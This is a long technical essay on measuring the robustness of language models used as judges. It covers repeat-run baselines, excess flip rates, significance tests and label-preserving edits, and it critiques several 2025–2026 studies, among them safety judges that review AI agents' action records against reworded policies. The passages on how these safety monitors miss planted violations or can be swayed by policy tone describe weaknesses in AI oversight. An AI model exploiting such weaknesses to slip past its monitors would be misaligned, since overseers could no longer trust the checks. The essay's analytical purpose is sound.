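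The word "slightly" is harder to defend. For a judge that repeats 91% of its verdicts, Lukassen and colleagues calculate that the excess is about 18% too low if the cue and chance act independently. But such a judge might always give the same verdict on 82% of items and choose between two answers at random on the other 18%. If a cue made it give the same answer on all of those random items, it would change half of those verdicts, or 9% of the total, and the excess would be zero. This is an extreme case, but cues and chance do seem to affect the same items. Among judges that report probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues found that cues in most tests flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. They note that this overlap lowers the excess further. The overlap makes little difference for judges that almost always repeat their verdicts.

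### Comparisons that create false effects

A judge that picks A with probability 0.7 on every item, with or without typos, is unaffected by the typos. An evaluator who compares one clean run with one corrupted run finds 42% disagreement. Comparing two clean runs also gives 42%, so subtracting this baseline correctly gives an effect of zero.

Some evaluators run the clean input three times and take the majority verdict, to get a steadier reference. The majority is A with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. A single corrupted run then disagrees with it

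$$0.784 \times 0.3 + 0.216 \times 0.7 = 38.6\%$$

of the time. Subtracting the 42% for two single runs gives −3.4 points, as if typos had made the judge more stable. The right baseline is a fourth clean run compared with the majority of the other three, which would also disagree 38.6% of the time.

Evaluators often introduce a larger error by keeping only the items that the judge got right on the clean input and counting how many it gets wrong after corruption. If A is always correct, this judge gets 70% of items right on the clean input, then gets 30% of those wrong on the corrupted text. All of these apparent failures are due to chance, because the judge has the same 70% chance of being right on each run. For the same reason, it would appear to correct itself on 70% of the items that it first got wrong.

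The survival rate is the share of correct clean verdicts that stay correct when the input is corrupted. It can overstate the damage from corruption because some verdicts would change anyway. For this judge, the rate is 70% under typos, but it is also 70% when the evaluator sends the clean text again. Calculating the rate for a clean repeat shows how much loss to expect without corruption.

When an evaluator counts items that flip at least once under several corruptions, the count includes noise from every run. With a much steadier judge that gives A 99% of the time, two clean runs disagree on only 2% of items. But if the evaluator compares one clean run with five other clean runs, at least one of the five will differ on about 5.9% of items. The baseline for five corruptions therefore needs five clean repeats.

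Similar care is necessary when testing whether unstable items are also the ones that flip under corruption. If the same clean run is used both to measure instability and as the reference for flips, an unusual verdict in that run raises both numbers and creates a correlation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) avoided this by measuring instability on 14 runs and flips against a separate one. They still found a positive correlation in all four models.

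### Is the excess larger than chance would produce?

In the typo test, suppose that 30 verdicts changed after typos and 12 changed on a repeat, including 5 that changed both times. Then 25 changed only after typos and 7 only on the repeat. If typos had no effect, each of these 32 verdicts would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would happen about 0.2% of the time. The typos therefore probably had an effect. This is *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

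Evaluators can also apply the test to whether each verdict is right or wrong, to see if accuracy changed. Flips from right to wrong then cancel out flips from wrong to right, as they do in the accuracy drop.

Lukassen and colleagues often had several corrupted versions of one item, such as eight emotional rewrites, so they used a *permutation test*. If a cue has no effect, sending a corrupted prompt is equivalent to sending the same item again. For an item with $k$ corrupted prompts, the test picks at random which of the $k + 1$ later verdicts counts as the repeat, and recalculates the excess. The p-value is essentially the share of 10,000 such shuffles in which the excess was at least as far from zero as the real one. With one corrupted prompt per item, this is the same as the coin-toss comparison. Because the test is based on the excess, it too cannot detect a cue's effect on items where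 the judge's verdict is a coin toss.

A statistically significant excess can still be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for its excess lies entirely above 5 percentage points. They compute the intervals by resampling whole items, because corrupted prompts from the same item are not independent.

### Fifteen judges on CALM's bias tests

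Lukassen and colleagues applied these methods to 15 judges in October 2026. Eight were *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The other seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The tests covered nine of CALM's biases, plus three additions, such as attaching a fake citation to the better answer instead of the worse one. Each judge received 13,251 corrupted prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

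The repeats make a large difference to the comparison. These are the results when a note after the two answers gave one assistant an identity, such as "refugee", which shouldn't affect the verdict:

| Judge | Agreement under corruption | Agreement on a repeat | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B (typed decision model) | 91% | 100% | 9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 91% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 2 points |
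| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

Kev and Qwen kept their verdicts equally often, but the notes caused Kev's flips, while Qwen flipped no more often than when it judged the same unchanged input again. In eleven tests, the verdict should stay the same. The median typed decision model looks more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of them if we compare raw agreement, but in only three if we compare how much more often each model flips than it does on a repeat.

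Each of the eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. An emotional tone and a change of order biased all of them. Tone also biased all five language models from 2026, with an excess of 29 to 38 points. Swapping the order hardly affected these five, with an excess of at most 6 points, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

The 5-point threshold removed many small effects. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 had a significant excess, but only 43 counted as biases. When a judge nearly always gives the same answer on repeated runs, a few flips are enough to make the excess significant.

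A low number of biases is not reassuring if the judge is noisy. Solar Decide showed the fewest biases, three, but seven more of its tests were inconclusive because it changed about one in ten verdicts when asked the same preference question again. It returns a probability without writing any text, so random word choice shouldn't be the reason. Temperature was not a reliable guide to how noisy a judge was. On those preference questions, Qwen3.8-27B changed 8.9% of its verdicts at temperature zero, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8% at its provider's default setting.

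The judges received each corrupted prompt only once, so the symmetric excess can't be calculated from this data. Repeating every corrupted prompt would have added 13,251 requests to the 15,195 that each judge already received. Repeating a random sample would take far fewer requests and would also show whether the cues make the judges noisier.

### Moral judgements and a noise floor that is too high

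Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used repeats to interpret a test of moral judgement. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assign blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Another model edited the dilemmas. The *surface edits* removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. The *point-of-view edits* retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary.

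Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and point-of-view edits changed 24.3%. Repeated runs of the same model on unedited dilemmas gave different verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, a rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the noise floor. They concluded that the effect of surface edits was largely within this noise, while the effect of point-of-view edits was well above it.

The surface-edit rate and the floor measure different things, however. The floor is the share of dilemmas on which three clean runs were not unanimous. The flip rate compares the most common verdict in those three runs with the verdict from a single run on the edited text. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a dilemma, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability $3p(1-p)$. A further clean run disagrees with the majority with probability

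$$p(1-p)\,\big[1 + 4p(1-p)\big]$$

which is always between one third and two thirds of the first figure. Applying this to the published floors gives the range in which a matching floor should lie:

| Model | Surface edits | Published floor | Matching floor | Point-of-view edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% | 22.8% |
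| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% | 27.0% |

For three of the four models, surface edits changed more verdicts than chance would. GPT-4.1's rate of changed verdicts exceeds even its published floor. The ranges are approximate because the calculation assumes independent runs and at most two competing verdicts per dilemma. Still, the claim that surface edits act like noise holds only for DeepSeek, though the effect is small, perhaps 1 to 6 points.

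Point-of-view edits clearly had a larger effect than chance, but the narration may not have caused the whole effect. The study describes its evaluation prompts as tailored to the form of each story, so the instructions may have changed along with the narration. Instructions alone had a strong effect on these models. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

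When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions and let the models reply with ordinary advice, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. This advice contained no labels, so another model had to read it and choose a category. Two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only 66.1%. Also, 21% of the replies to unedited dilemmas were put in a "no verdict" category that the models rarely used when they had to choose a label. Some of the 55% therefore reflects how the replies were sorted rather than a change in judgement.

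### False flips from reading the answer

Software that extracts an answer from a reply can create flips even when the answer has not changed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from this. They gave seven models questions from six test sets, in 12 differently worded templates. They scored the answers with traditional methods, which either compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options or searched the reply for text in an expected format, and with a grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer.

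Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

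Rules can work well if they recognise equivalent answers. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that simplifies expressions before comparing them, so $1/2$ and $0.5$ count as the same. Rankings were then about as stable as with the grader (0.96 for both).

Individual answers can change even when the average accuracy is stable. People also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions, and 14% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Across all six test sets, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the sampled questions, but for only 52% of the hardest science questions. Poor scoring had exaggerated the sensitivity to wording but didn't account for all of it.

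The grader also makes judgements, and its errors can hide or create differences. If it marked every reply as correct, accuracy would be 100% under every template and the models would appear perfectly robust. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that their grader was not this unreliable, because its decisions closely matched the majority view of human annotators. Its task was also easier than most judging, because it could see the correct answer. When GPT-4o-mini graded the science questions instead, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers fell from 2.0 points when Gemini graded them to 0.5. Grading the same replies twice, and checking a sample of those marked correct, would show how much a grader adds to the variation.

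Extraction can also fail when the model under test is a judge. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, software could not find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. The judge had to explain its choice before giving a verdict, and some explanations hit the length limit before reaching one. Ayyagari thinks the judge was repeating itself in a loop, probably because the pilot allowed it very little reasoning. If an evaluator counted a missing verdict as a separate verdict, these failures alone could make up to $2 \times 0.24 \times 0.76 = 36\%$ of pairs of runs disagree. Ayyagari excluded the failures, and in the main test required the judge to fill in a form with a field for the verdict. At least 99.8% of replies then contained a verdict.

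Ties also need a rule, because three of the typed decision models always return the first option when both have a probability of exactly 50%. Counting that as a choice would make an undecided judge look biased towards the first position, so Lukassen and colleagues treated such replies as having no verdict. They point out that this slightly understates the bias of the two models that gave the most ties, because a cue that pushes a judge to 50% has still had an effect.

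## Which changes should leave a judgement alone, and which should alter it?

Running the judge again on the clean input shows how many verdicts would have changed anyway, but not whether the other flips were mistakes, because the change to the input may also have changed the correct verdict. If a stray zero turns 70 °C into 700 °C in the preferred answer, a good judge should stop preferring it.

A corruption is *label-preserving* if it leaves the correct verdict as it was. With $y(x)$ for the correct judgement of input $x$, the condition is:

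$$y(T(x)) = y(x)$$

The condition concerns the correct verdict, which can stay the same when the meaning changes. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of research on language models, distinguishes the two. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage changes its meaning, but usually not the correct answer to a question about it.

Label preservation fails when a corruption destroys information that the judge needs, as when fog hides the object in a photograph or a typo deletes the word "not". It also fails when a paraphrase changes the meaning, as from "take this with food" to "take this before food", or when the corrupted feature is part of what the judge is supposed to assess. Typos don't affect whether an answer about boiling points is true, but a judge that marks school essays for writing quality should deduct marks for them.

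### What happens to the flip rate when labels change

Suppose typos change the correct verdict on 50 of 1,000 items. A perfect judge changes its verdict on exactly those 50, so its flip rate is 5%. A judge that ignores typos has a flip rate of 0% and looks better, although it is now wrong on all 50. Subtracting the repeat flip rate doesn't help, because the perfect judge never flips on a repeat, so its excess flip rate is still 5%. If the evaluator marks the new verdicts against the old labels, the perfect judge's strict robustness is only 95%.

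More generally, let $v$ be the share of items whose correct verdict changed, $u$ the share on which the judge flipped without good reason, and $m$ the share on which it should have flipped and didn't. Then:

$$F_T = v - m + u \qquad\text{so}\qquad u + m \ge |F_T - v|$$

With $v$ at 5%, a flip rate of 5% could come from a perfect judge or from one that missed all 50 necessary flips and made 50 unnecessary ones. A flip rate of 2% would mean that the judge missed at least 30 necessary flips.

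Invalid items, where the edit changes the correct verdict, matter most when the judge is good. Suppose 5% of edits are invalid, and a judge flips on all of those and on 1% of the rest. About 84% of its flips are then correct. Adversarial testing makes this worse, because a program that searches for edits that flip the judge's verdict will tend to keep the invalid ones.

### How researchers have checked the assumption

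Image researchers have mostly assumed that their changes preserve the correct label, because they limit themselves to changes that people can barely see. In text, a reader can see every swapped word, so the tester has to show that the correct answer stayed the same. Wang, Wang and Yang cite an earlier study of several popular ways of altering text, in which a significant portion of the altered examples had a different correct label or left human raters in strong disagreement about it.

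Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) carried out a more careful check in *EST-PRM*. They were testing process reward models, which grade a chain of reasoning step by step, and altered the chains in ways that should not affect the grade. They inserted steps that repeated earlier ones, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or added confident phrases such as "clearly". Three graduate researchers independently judged whether each of 500 altered chains had the same final answer and whether its reasoning was still valid, without knowing the type of change or the models' scores. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, which indicates good agreement.

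| Change | Final answer kept | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

About one in nine reordered chains was invalid, even though the reordering program was written to preserve the dependencies between steps. At least 5.4% of reordered chains kept the right answer but no longer made sense as reasoning. These chains count as label-preserving under the formal definition used by Shihab and colleagues, which depends only on the final answer, but a model that grades individual steps ought to give them a lower score.

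Shihab and colleagues removed the chains that the annotators rejected, but that does not remove invalid chains from the rest of the test set. If nobody screened the other reordered chains, about 11% of them were probably invalid too, and even a perfect grader should change its score on the invalid ones.

### Is the narrator's point of view irrelevant to a moral verdict?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's moral dilemmas are harder to classify. Retelling a story from a different point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts, far more than repeated runs did. The argument for calling these changes errors is that blame depends on what people did and why, so a broken promise is equally bad whether it is described in the first or third person. If the judge accepts every sentence as true, both versions describe the same events and should get the same verdict.

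But someone who posts a dilemma online is also the source of the facts and has a stake in the verdict. A reader might suspect that "I only raised my voice a little" leaves something out, and would have less reason to if a neutral narrator said the same about someone else. In that case, the retelling changes the evidence but not the events. First-person wording can also reveal remorse or self-justification, which matters if the verdict is about the person as well as the act.

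If the instructions tell the judge to treat the account as accurate, a change in point of view is close to label-preserving. Without that instruction, an evaluator could have one group of people judge the original stories and another judge the retellings. If the two groups assign blame differently, a model whose judgements shift in the same direction is at least responding to the change as people do. This would not prove that the shift is justified, because the narration might mislead people too.

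### Judges that never change their verdict

A judge that answers "safe" to everything has a flip rate of zero under every corruption. Kappa doesn't help identify it, because observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. To identify such a judge, the evaluator needs meaning-changing edits, for which $y(M(x)) \neq y(x)$. The *detection rate* is the share of these edits after which the verdict changes as it should.

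| Judge | Flip rate under corruption | Detection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Judges of edited scientific claims (Chen and colleagues) | 5.5% | 31.9% | 26 points |

The first two judges have very different flip rates, but neither responds to meaning, so each has zero difference between its flip rates on meaning-changing and meaning-preserving edits. In 2021, Wang, Wang and Yang recommended that researchers use both kinds of edit. Meaning-changing edits need checking too, because an edit meant to make an answer worse may leave it just as good.

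### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs layout changes and paraphrases with a *label-flip* test, in which a model rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the marking criteria but keeps its topic and structure. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and a person reviewed the results. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The average scores below are for two benchmarks of harmful requests, where most verdicts are yes or no:

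| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Each score is the share of verdicts that match the expected label, not the share that flipped, so a judge loses marks for verdicts that were already wrong before the edit. On FORTRESS, the judges did no better on the label-flip test than guessing between two verdicts, but they still noticed some of the violations. If the exact copies and the rewritten responses come from the same items, the accuracy scores imply that between 33% and 67% of verdicts changed. A judge that ignored every edit would have scored about 17%, because it would have been right only where its original verdict was wrong.

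The team behind the harness concluded that judges handle formatting changes worse than changes in meaning. Results on exact copies weaken that conclusion. On PERSUADE, a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected grade on only 37.5% of exact copies, so their scores of 35% to 52.5% after layout changes are no evidence that layout did any damage. HarmBench offers some support, since layout changes lowered scores by 7 to 18 points, but the team took only ten items from each of three benchmarks, including these two.

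The human reviewer found nothing to correct in the edits for these benchmarks, but finding no invalid items in a sample of only ten is compatible with a true rate of invalid items as high as 26%. Some of the drop on FORTRESS paraphrases could therefore come from paraphrases that changed the label.

The harness also edits records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. These edits needed much more human correction. The reviewer revised 14 of the 16 records in which GPT-4o tried to introduce violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered, but only two of those it tried to make compliant. After the corrections, three of the judges caught 14 of the 16 violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and correctly passed 15 of the 16 compliant records, so most of its errors were missed violations.

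### MAWILE

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets developers test a judge with 16 kinds of harmless edit and seven kinds of damage. The harmless edits include typos, paraphrases and reordered marking criteria. The damage includes a false statement, a missing final section, an unnecessary refusal and a new requirement in the question that the answer does not meet. Every edit has an expected effect on the verdict, and a separate model rejects edits that don't do what they should.

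Which edits are harmless depends on the criteria. In one audit, the model that planned the tests left out changes in length, because the criteria rewarded depth and a longer answer might deserve a higher grade. The tool also doesn't damage answers in pairwise tests, because the damage may not change which answer is better. If the judge already prefers the 70-degree answer, damaging the 100-degree answer should not change the verdict, and slightly damaging the 70-degree answer may still leave it the better of the two.

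Hassell and colleagues tested three judges on MT-Bench, where they graded conversations from 1 to 10, and on GSM8K, where they decided whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. These are the results when the model Kimi K3 wrote the edits:

| Judge | Test set | Repeat flip rate | Flip rate, harmless edits | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | MT-Bench | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
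| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MT-Bench | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GSM8K | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GSM8K | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, Gemma missed the most damage (last column), although it looks like the most robust judge in the other columns. On GSM8K, it noticed fewer than one in ten damaged solutions, even though its verdicts on the originals were 90.8% accurate. A judge that accepts nearly every solution could produce both GSM8K results if most of the original solutions were correct.

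The flip rate and the detection rate for graded answers may not be directly comparable. In the audit that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, a grade had to move by more than one point to count as a flip after a harmless edit, but any drop after a damaging edit counted as a detection. A judge whose grades vary randomly by half a point would therefore record some detections but no flips. Counting every drop after a harmless edit as well would show how many detections to expect by chance.

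Detection rates also depend on which model writes the edits. Switching the editor from Kimi K3 to Qwen3.8-Max changed flip rates by an average of 0.5 points but detection rates by 7.5. DeepSeek's detection rate on GSM8K was 19 points lower with Qwen's edits, presumably because the planted mistakes were harder to spot. It is therefore safest to compare judges on the same damaged answers.

In the detailed audit, DeepSeek never lowered its grade when an edit broke a formatting requirement, which gives a detection rate of zero. It may have missed the error, or it may have detected it but treated formatting as largely irrelevant to the criteria it was applying. Its sensitivity to the order of the criteria is easier to interpret. Reordering them changed 15.9% of its grades, compared with 4.0% on a repeat, and one conversation's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

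### Reversing the answer or the marking criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used only edits that change meaning. They suspected that judges' verdicts depend too much on the wording of the marking criteria, because a classifier that read only the criterion, not the answer, could predict a judge's verdicts surprisingly well. That result alone is weak evidence, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. So they built pairs of answers to the same medical question, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. Mistral-7B wrote the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, judged whether each one met the criterion.

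| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share of 493 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the good answer, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the good answer, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Bagaria and colleagues write that the judgement did not change for 39.6% of the pairs, but their counts give 219 of 493, or 44.4%. The 39.6% figure may be a mistake, since it matches the share of bad answers that the judge passed.

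The judge could barely tell good answers from bad. It passed 59.4% of the good ones and 39.6% of the bad ones, so it was right about 60% of the time. Bagaria and colleagues describe these verdicts as "sticky", which suggests that the judge settles on a verdict and keeps it, but its two verdicts on each pair matched slightly less often than the 48% expected if they were independent. Some of the pairs may also have been faulty. Bagaria and colleagues inspected them by hand but don't report how many small errors remained. They also ran the models at temperature 1 without measuring how often the judge changed its verdict when given the same answer again.

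A second experiment kept the answers the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. Nearly all the others failed both the criterion and its reverse, including 82.4% of all Gemma's answers.

A judge can be right to give the same verdict on a criterion and its reversed version. Suppose the criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed version is "advises the patient not to see a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The verdict must change only if the reversed criterion is a strict denial of the original, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". Unless all the reversed criteria had this form, the low reversal rates overstate how often the judge failed.

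### Safety judges under reworded policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both kinds of change on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy. They changed only the policy. Label preservation is especially important here because the policy defines the correct verdict.

Three kinds of rewording were meant to change nothing. They altered the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each reworded policy with the original on six points:

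- how strong its obligations are (*must* or *should*)
- which behaviour it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies in case of doubt
- how serious a risk has to be

A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed that all six were unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and Weng, Feng and Xie had the rest rewritten until they passed too. Two other kinds of rewording were meant to make a slight difference. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. The annotators found no difference in 30% of these, so many of them were harmless too.

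The larger, deliberate change replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict policy told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean towards "safe". The table gives each judge's repeat flip rate at temperature zero, the excess flips for the equivalent rewordings, and the share of verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies:

| Judge | Repeat flip rate | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
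|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The study's headline result is that equivalent rewordings flip up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the repeat rate. That figure is DeepSeek's when exceptions were moved. Gemini's was higher, at 10.4 points, when sentence structure changed, but DeepSeek's result is more reliable. In a later run of the same test, DeepSeek's figure was 9.5 points, while Gemini's fell to 2.1. Gemini also returned many replies without a readable verdict, and counting all of these as flips would raise its average excess across the three rewordings from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

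The judges tested by Weng and colleagues do distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones, though four of the five also respond to some rewordings that they should ignore. Even DeepSeek flipped about 14% of its verdicts when exceptions moved, including those it would have flipped anyway, and 70.5% when the policy became lenient. These figures contradict the study's conclusion that judges respond to both kinds of change "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

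Moving an exception may also change a policy's meaning slightly. In Weng and colleagues' example, the original forbids sharing private information "without verified authorization". The new version adds that sharing with authorization "is acceptable", which the original left open. Someone could have authorization to share an address and still have good reason not to. If the other rewordings resemble this one, some of DeepSeek's flips may be sensible readings of a slightly different policy, even though the annotators unanimously approved the rewordings. Their synonym example also replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a hospital might authorize the release of a record without the patient's consent.

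### Does a lenient policy require so many flips?

Nearly all the flips between the strict and lenient policies went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. The direction of the flips shows that a judge reads the policy, but not that it applies the policy to the case. A judge that ignored the agent's actions, and answered "unsafe" whenever the policy sounded strict and "safe" whenever it sounded lenient, would also pass this test.

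ASSEBench, one of the two main test sets, allows a stricter check because each record has one human label given under strict instructions and another given under lenient ones. Weng and colleagues call a case *clear* if the two labels match and *ambiguous* if they differ. A judge that followed the human labels would change its verdict on every ambiguous case and on no clear one. The four smaller judges changed 34% to 78% of their verdicts on ambiguous cases, but also 30% to 68% on clear ones. Some of the changes on clear cases may be justified, because ASSEBench's instructions differed from the policies in this study. Still, the judges seem to have responded much more to the general tone of the policy than to the differences between cases.

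### Which clean verdict do the flips count against?

The size of the smaller effects depends on which verdicts are compared to count flips. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on the original policy and took the majority verdict as the *anchor*. One part of their appendix counts flips against this anchor, but the formal definition compares two single runs.

If flips are counted against the anchor, the repeat flip rate is too high a baseline, as in the earlier example of a majority of three clean runs. With two possible verdicts, the formulas above put the matching baseline between half the repeat flip rate and all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's flip rate averaged 5.5% under the equivalent rewordings and its repeat flip rate was 6.3%, which gives the published excess of −0.8 points. Its matching baseline would be between 3.15% and 6.3%, so the excess could be anywhere from −0.8 to about 2.4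 points. The same correction would put GPT-5.4-mini's average excess between the published 1.1 points and 4.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol still looks steadier than the other judges, but its apparent immunity to rewording may be partly an artefact of the baseline.

### What can 31% of flips on clear cases mean?

Weng and colleagues call a flip *unreasonable* if it happens on a clear case under an equivalent rewording. Among the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of flips were unreasonable. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They present this as a remaining failure, even though this judge had no excess flips.

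The 31% is a share of the judge's flips, not of its verdicts. The frontier judge appears to have been tested on 100 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones, each under five rewordings, of which three were equivalent. If its flips were random and spread evenly over all 750 combinations, 40% would count as unreasonable, because $100 \times 3 = 300$ of the combinations pair a clear case with an equivalent rewording. The observed 31% is lower, as it might be for a judge whose flips do not depend on the rewording but are somewhat more common on ambiguous cases.

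A rough estimate supports the same conclusion. At an average flip rate of about 6%, GPT-5.6 Sol made some 46 flips in the 750 comparisons. About 14 of these (31%) were among the 300 comparisons in which a flip would be unreasonable. That is a rate of roughly 5%, slightly below the judge's repeat flip rate. Noise on clear cases is still a defect, but rewording the policy may not have caused it.

The share of flips that are unreasonable can also rise when a judge improves. Suppose 10 of a judge's 40 flips are unreasonable. If a new version avoids 20 of the other 30, the unreasonable share rises from 25% to 50%, although the judge is more stable and no worse on any case.

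The excess flip rate on clear cases avoids this problem. Counting only readable replies, it was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. All four results were statistically significant. They are better evidence than the 18% to 43% figures that rewording changes verdicts on cases where people agree.

Even an unreasonable flip can be an improvement. In one clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled this "unsafe" in every clean run. After the exceptions were moved, the judge answered "safe". The flip shows that the judge is unstable, but the second verdict is correct.

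### What the Policy Invariance Score assumes

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a *Policy Invariance Score*, where 1 is best:

$$\mathrm{PIS} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 5\,\big(0.4\,[E]_+ + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\big)\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the average excess flip rate under equivalent rewordings, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of all flips that are unreasonable.

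The excess has the largest weight but little influence, because its values are small. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an excess of 3.6% lowers the score by $5 \times 0.4 \times 0.036 = 0.07$, while an unreasonable share of 31% lowers it by $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.31 = 0.47$. GPT-5.6 Sol has no deduction for the excess or the direction of its flips, so its score of 0.54, which the study labels "fragile", is due entirely to the 31% unreasonable share. A judge whose flips were pure noise, spread evenly over the same cases, would score 0.40 whether it flipped on 1% of verdicts or 20%.

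Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They chose the multiplier of 5 to put the worst result in their sample close to zero, so labels such as "fragile" have no fixed meaning outside this group of judges. When they tried 2,000 random sets of weights, GPT-5.4-mini almost always came first. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the weights, but every version used the same three measures. The policy matters more than the weights. Under a second safety policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the four smaller judges to the largest.

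The score also fails to penalise a judge that looks only at the policy's tone and ignores what the agent did. Such a judge would answer "unsafe" under the original policy and all its equivalent rewordings, so it would have no excess flips and no unreasonable ones. When the policy became lenient, all its verdicts would change in the expected direction, giving it a perfect score of 1.

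## Which judgements flip, and in which direction?

A flip rate of 3% measures how many verdicts changed, 30 in a thousand, but not which ones changed or what they changed to. Flips on close calls usually do less harm than flips on clear cases. Flips shift the overall result if most of them go the same way, while flips in opposite directions cancel out.

### Why close calls flip first

An image classifier returns the label with the highest score, and the margin is that label's lead over the runner-up. Kalita and Singh prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the label can flip only if the margin on the clean input is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the change in the scores. The result holds for any judge that picks the highest score.

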